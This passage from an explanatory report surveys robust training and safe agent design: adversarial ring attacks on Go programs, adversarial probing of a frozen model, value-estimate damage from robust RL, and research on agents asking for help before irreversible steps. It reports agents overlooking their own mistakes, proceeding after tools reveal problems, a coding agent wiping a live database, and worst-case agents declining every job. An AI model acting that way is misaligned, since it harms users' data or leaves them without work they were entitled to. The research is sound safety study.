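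The defenses did help. The fresh adversary beat the program from the nine-round loop at 512 visits but almost never at 4,096, whereas the original attack had easily carried over to deep searches. Training against any one known attack also took little computation. Within the loop, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, if someone can find the attacks with less computation.

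The programs failed to generalize. To a person, the rings in these attacks are minor variations on one idea, and a novice can learn the defense from a short explanation. The programs learned to handle the rings in their training data but lost to rings of a slightly different size or with different stones inside. Because the transformer lost too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself may settle on a way of judging groups that works in nearly all its games but fails on rings. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while someone is attacking it.

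These results are more than two years old. According to KataGo's update log, the first official release with transformer networks came in July 2026, and self-play switched to them in late August. They are listed as stronger and more efficient, but the log includes no test against ring attacks. The earlier transformer was vulnerable, so the switch is no reason to assume the weakness is gone.

In ordinary play, KataGo is still stronger than any human player. The top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one in July 2026, but with a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Most observers had expected Shin to win no more than one game.

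A month later, the former world champion Ke Jie told a livestream audience that people can now beat the best programs by playing chaotic moves that look foolish. He said this works even when the program starts with a nine-stone advantage, according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). This is one player's remark rather than a test of the newest networks, but it fits the pattern of 2022 to 2024.

### The same pattern elsewhere

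Repairing one weakness can expose another outside Go too. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. A trained attacker fooled the network in 91.2% of attempts. Adversarial training reduced that attacker's success rate to 16.2%, but also lowered the network's accuracy without an attack from about 96% to 94.5%. When the researchers retrained the attacker, it found a weak point it had not used before.

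Finding attacks faster would help, since that was the bottleneck in the Go experiment. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for starting situations in which a policy fails, without training an attacker. It keeps a varied collection of these situations so that one type of failure doesn't crowd out the rest. The nine-round loop lacked this variety, as all its adversaries used some version of the ring.

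The loop can revise programs instead of network weights. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) let opposing robot programs adapt to each other over eight generations. The programs learned to recover their tasks and developed some defenses, but some failures kept recurring. The paper recommends testing each new version against earlier opponents as well as the latest one. One related project it lists is COvolve, in which language models write both the policies and the environments that challenge them.

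The training on harmful openings that Qi and colleagues devised for language models is similar to adversarial training but simpler. They fixed the attack in advance, and protection weakened on openings longer than those in training. An adversary that adapted during training might have found the longer openings, but its search would still have stopped somewhere. The Go results suggest that an attacker who can practice against a frozen copy of the final model would look just beyond that point. A company can make this harder by limiting how often outsiders may query its agent.

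### Accuracy about the actions not taken

Robust training can damage what a policy has learned about the actions it rejects. Korkmaz (2026), in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, studied methods that protect an agent from small distortions of its observations, such as slight changes to the pixels of a video game. Here Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total reward from taking action a in state s. The policy counts as robust if

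argmax over a of Q(s, a) = argmax over a of Q(ŝ, a) for every ŝ within distance ε of s.

This means that no distortion smaller than ε changes which action the agent rates highest. One common method adds a penalty during training that grows as any such distortion comes closer to making the agent rate another action highest.

The penalty falls as the gap between the top action's estimated value and the others' widens, whether or not the gap is real. In an example based on Korkmaz's proof, three actions are worth 1, 0.11 and 0.10. Suppose training raises the first and third estimates by 5% and lowers the second by 5%, which gives 1.05, 0.1045 and 0.105. With ε at 0.1, the penalty falls by about 0.10 in total, while the ordinary training error rises by at most 0.01. The false estimates therefore have a lower total loss, so training moves toward them. The agent still picks the best action, but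 it ranks the other two in the wrong order.

To see whether this happens in practice, Korkmaz made trained agents play three Atari games and forced them, in a random share of states, to take either their second-rated action or their lowest-rated one. These are the average drops in score over all shares from none to all, where 0 means no loss and 1 means a fall to the game's minimum:

| Game | Forced action | Standard training | Robust training |
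|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Second-rated | 0.191 | 0.449 |
| BankHeist | Lowest-rated | 0.398 | 0.311 |
| RoadRunner | Second-rated | 0.247 | 0.414 |
| RoadRunner | Lowest-rated | 0.393 | 0.345 |
| Freeway | Second-rated | 0.302 | 0.351 |
| Freeway | Lowest-rated | 0.311 | 0.241 |

For the standard agents, the lowest-rated action did more harm than the second-rated one, as it should, though only barely in Freeway. For the robust agents, the second-rated action did more harm in all three games. In *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz reports similar damage from another robust training method, RADIAL.

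Korkmaz concludes that there is a fundamental trade-off between robustness and accurate value estimates, but the evidence is narrower. The proofs show that the trade-off can arise in constructed examples. The experiments test distorted observations in a few old video games, not uncertainty about who deleted a table. The robust agents also scored about as well as the standard ones when they could take their top-ranked action.

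But an agent can't always take its first choice. Suppose robust training has taught the migration agent to report missing tables, and the reporting system is down. The agent must then choose between restoring the tables and continuing without them, and its ranking of those two options may be close to random.

### Choosing the set

A large uncertainty set can make an agent too cautious to be useful. Suppose the migration agent can decline a job at a loss of 2.5, while a missing table can lead to a loss of 3. An agent that minimizes its worst-case loss will decline every migration, even if tables go missing in only one run in 100 and the average loss from them would be 0.03.

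Learned estimates of future reward can also become too pessimistic. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports unstable training on a simulated four-legged robot when the adversary influenced the agent's estimates but the policy did not train against the same disturbances. The suggested explanation is that the estimates gradually became far too pessimistic. Removing the adversary from the estimates made training steadier and improved performance when there was no attack, but the estimates were then too optimistic to capture the worst case.

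A small set has the opposite problem, because the guarantee doesn't cover events outside it. If the company allows for slip rates up to 5%, the agent always restores. If a first slip then raises the rate to 15%, the agent should stop after an early slip, but under its plan it keeps restoring, and the company has no guarantee about the resulting losses.

The company also can't avoid the choice by including every possibility it can think of. Reporting looked safe because its loss was 3 under both causes. If the company adds the possibility that nobody reads the report until morning and that the delay leads to a loss of 12, reporting has the highest worst-case loss of the three actions. The random mixture of restoring and pressing on then gives the best guarantee, with an average loss of 5.26, even if someone nearly always reads the reports within minutes.

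## Recognizing an unfamiliar state and asking for help

In the last section, reporting a missing table gave the best guarantee only because someone had listed the possible causes and the loss under each. A designer who can't do that can still set one default action, such as stopping, handing over control or asking what to do, for every state the agent doesn't recognize. The same default covers a broken table, a full disk and any problem nobody foresaw. For this to work, the agent must detect that a state is unfamiliar, the default must do little harm, and the agent must learn from the answers so that it doesn't keep asking the same question.

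### Acting only where plausible models agree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, detect unfamiliar states by looking for disagreement. Their agent considers many models of the demonstrator, each of which is a complete policy with a prior probability. At every step, it does the following:

1. Update the models' probabilities by Bayes' rule, using every action the demonstrator has taken so far.
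2. Rank the models, and keep each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models above it. (α is a small number that the designer chooses.)
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
4. Choose an action with these probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent lets the demonstrator act.

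Suppose two models remain. One restores a broken table 90% of the time and reports it 10% of the time, and the other restores it 60% of the time and reports it 40% of the time. The agent then restores the table 60% of the time, reports it 10% of the time and asks for help 30% of the time.

The 3.5 billion policies that fit the flawless migrations differ completely in what they do in M, the damaged state. For each of the three options, some policy never chooses it, so every option gets probability zero and the agent is certain to ask. One answer from the administrator is enough if every model responds to damage the same way throughout the run. If the models have a separate rule for each step, an answer settles only that step, and the agent may need up to 20.

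Let w be the prior probability of the true model of the demonstrator, A the number of actions and θₜ the probability of asking at step t. Cohen and colleagues proved that, however long the run,

expected value of Σ θₜ³ ≤ A(24/w + 12)/α³.

Since the sum is finite, the agent must ask for help less and less often. The true model also provably stays among the kept ones throughout the run with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the agent never chooses an action that the demonstrator would never take.

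A further bound covers events, such as the loss of the database. Suppose the event has probability b within t steps when the demonstrator acts, and let K be t² times the right-hand side above. The probability that the agent causes the event while the true model is among the kept ones is then at most roughly

K / [ln(K/27b)]³.

This bound goes to zero as b does, but extremely slowly. With w at 0.01, α at 0.0001 and three actions, the true model stays in the set with probability at least 99%, but for a run of 20 steps, the bound falls below 1 only if b is smaller than about 1 in 10^600,000. The theorem shows that such a guarantee can exist, but a company can't use it to determine how safe its agent is.

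The method did much better in a small simulation, where the agent learned to choose restaurants for a travel agency's three fussy clients. The agent started with about half a million models. No client ever left, and the agent asked the demonstrator an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps across 20 runs.

All of this requires the true demonstrator to be among the models. If every model ignores the condition of the tables, they all predict that the demonstrator would continue in M, and the agent never asks for help. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is often unrealistic. The bound on events also requires an action to have the same effect whoever chooses it, which isn't true of a migration agent that sometimes sends a different command from the one it chose.

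### Asking before an irreversible mistake

Suppose an agent migrating data has to choose between two commands it has never tried, one of which finishes the migration while the other wipes the only copy of the data. It can't experiment to find out which is which, because a wrong guess would wipe the data. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can instead ask a mentor, who shows what they would do.

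Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. For example, if a million steps are spread evenly over 10,000 kinds of state, and an answer about one kind reveals nothing about the others, an agent that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 kinds. If it guesses wrong half the time, it makes about 450,000 mistakes. If each mistake has a 1 in 40,000 chance of being catastrophic, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

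The agent can do better if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn and if answers carry over between similar states. Under the second condition, called *local generalization*, using the mentor's answer from state s′ in state s raises the risk by at most L × (distance between s and s′), for some constant L. The agent follows a policy learned from the mentor's answers and occasionally asks at random to keep that policy accurate. It also asks whenever the policy proposes an action that the mentor has not recommended in any sufficiently similar state. Learning keeps mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar states limits the harm from each one. As runs get longer, the total extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks both go to zero.

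Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to tasks where actions affect later states and nobody resets the environment. The agent's average performance approaches the mentor's, and the number of questions in T steps grows at most as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a state. Leaving out constants, this gives:

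| Features | Questions in a million steps | Increase in run length that halves the share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 (3%) | 16 times |
| 3 | 178,000 (18%) | 256 times |
| 10 | 534,000 (53%) | 4.2 million times |

The agent in this theory starts with no knowledge, and Plaut and colleagues expect that it would ask many fewer questions if it started with some data. With recorded migrations, the agent would not need to ask about intact tables, but it would still need to ask about broken ones.

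Sometimes no mentor is available. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, let the agent either abstain for a reward of zero or act for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. Their agent acts only on inputs close enough to familiar ones, and stops acting where experience has shown that acting is harmful. They proved that an agent that always acts on its first input can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. But if every input is very unfamiliar, no method can guarantee good results, because an agent that abstains learns nothing about what acting would have done.

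### What agents notice and when they ask

These guarantees depend on recognizing unfamiliar states, and language-model agents often overlook even their own mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In 38.5% of the runs with an identifiable first mistake, the agent never acknowledged it. When agents did acknowledge the mistake, it was usually after an error message. They caught it unprompted in only about one run in seven. If the migration agent overlooked 38.5% of its broken tables and restored the rest, its average loss would be 0.91 per run instead of 0.20.

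Noticing a mistake was neither necessary nor sufficient for recovery. Software agents showed no sign in their reasoning of noticing the mistake in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time, because tests revealed errors and confirmed when they were fixed. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks. Other language models judged whether an agent had noticed, so these figures are approximate.

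A separate detector could watch the agent for mistakes. When Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run, the best found it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A much smaller model that they trained on labeled mistakes did better, even on scientific tasks absent from its training data. But it read finished runs, so the test doesn't show that it could interrupt an agent in time.

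*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents hold back when they should, using 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task. The other is the same except for a single change, such as a broken tool or conflicting records, that makes acting wrong. The best of 17 models handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. In 74% of the failures where the problem emerged during the task, the agent went ahead after a tool's output had revealed the problem, so better detection alone would not have prevented those failures. The models were no more likely to hold back from tasks that changed something than from tasks that only required a report.

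Agents that can ask for help often don't, or they ask the wrong questions. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues removed three to five pieces of information from each of 300 programming and database tasks. Most of the gaps became apparent only during the work, and a simulated colleague answered relevant questions. With all the information, the four models tested solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for it, the best solved fewer than 40%. GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the gaps in these tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61%, but almost half its questions were irrelevant.

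Training can improve how a model asks for help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking about missing information without asking irrelevant questions. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database tasks. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) poses a harder problem, in which an agent must learn when to hand over control to an expert it never interacts with during training.

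### When stopping or asking does harm

Stopping a migration halfway may leave customers unable to log in, although Liaw and Plaut assume that abstaining is always harmless. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Stopping at that point leaves the traveler without a flight.

One reply is to make the default less abrupt. The instructions in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tell an agent to quit if it can't rule out harm from any available action, but distinguish this from cases where a safe action remains or the agent can safely gather more information first. A migration agent could read the deletion log before deciding whether to stop. Another is to raise the question just before an irreversible step. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) warns that an agent that silently fills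 a gap with an assumption gives a person no chance to intervene. It proposes a checkpoint that blocks an action when the agent lacks information, verification or authority.

Help can also come too late. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) found that asking a supervisor helped agents that had learned the wrong goal, but that they often asked only after making mistakes. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the cost of delay by withholding information from agents and supplying it at a chosen point. These are the shares of tool-use tasks that agents solved at least once in three attempts:

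| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing input, such as a data source |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

A late answer about the input was worse than no answer, perhaps because it disrupted work that the agent could no longer redo. But in software tasks, learning about a missing constraint 90% of the way through still raised success from 56% to 68%. When the researchers let three models decide whether and when to ask in simulated office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

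Some dangerous states look ordinary. The coding agent that wiped a live database in July 2026 had supplied a valid address, so a detector might have found nothing unusual until the tables were gone. A database with one broken table also closely resembles an intact one. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good description of the two states would place them far apart, and that the agent needs only the distances between states, not the description. They concede that this amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar states, which nobody has. The software results suggest that having the environment expose errors is more practical. A program that checks every table after each command would catch a broken table even if the agent missed it.

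Frequent questions can cancel the benefit of automation. Suppose each question adds a loss of 0.25 for the administrator's time and the wait. A migration agent that asks after every slip and then restores the table loses 0.25 per run on average. If its detector also raises a false alarm on 10% of intact steps, the agent asks roughly two unnecessary questions per run and its average loss rises to about 0.75. It would do better to stop at the first slip without asking, which loses 0.55 on average.

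Learning from the answers should make false alarms rarer, since the agent needn't ask again about a state that the administrator has called normal. But no two states of a real database are exactly alike, so the agent has to decide how closely a new state must match one the administrator has called normal. With a looser standard, the agent asks fewer questions but also mistakes more broken tables for intact ones.
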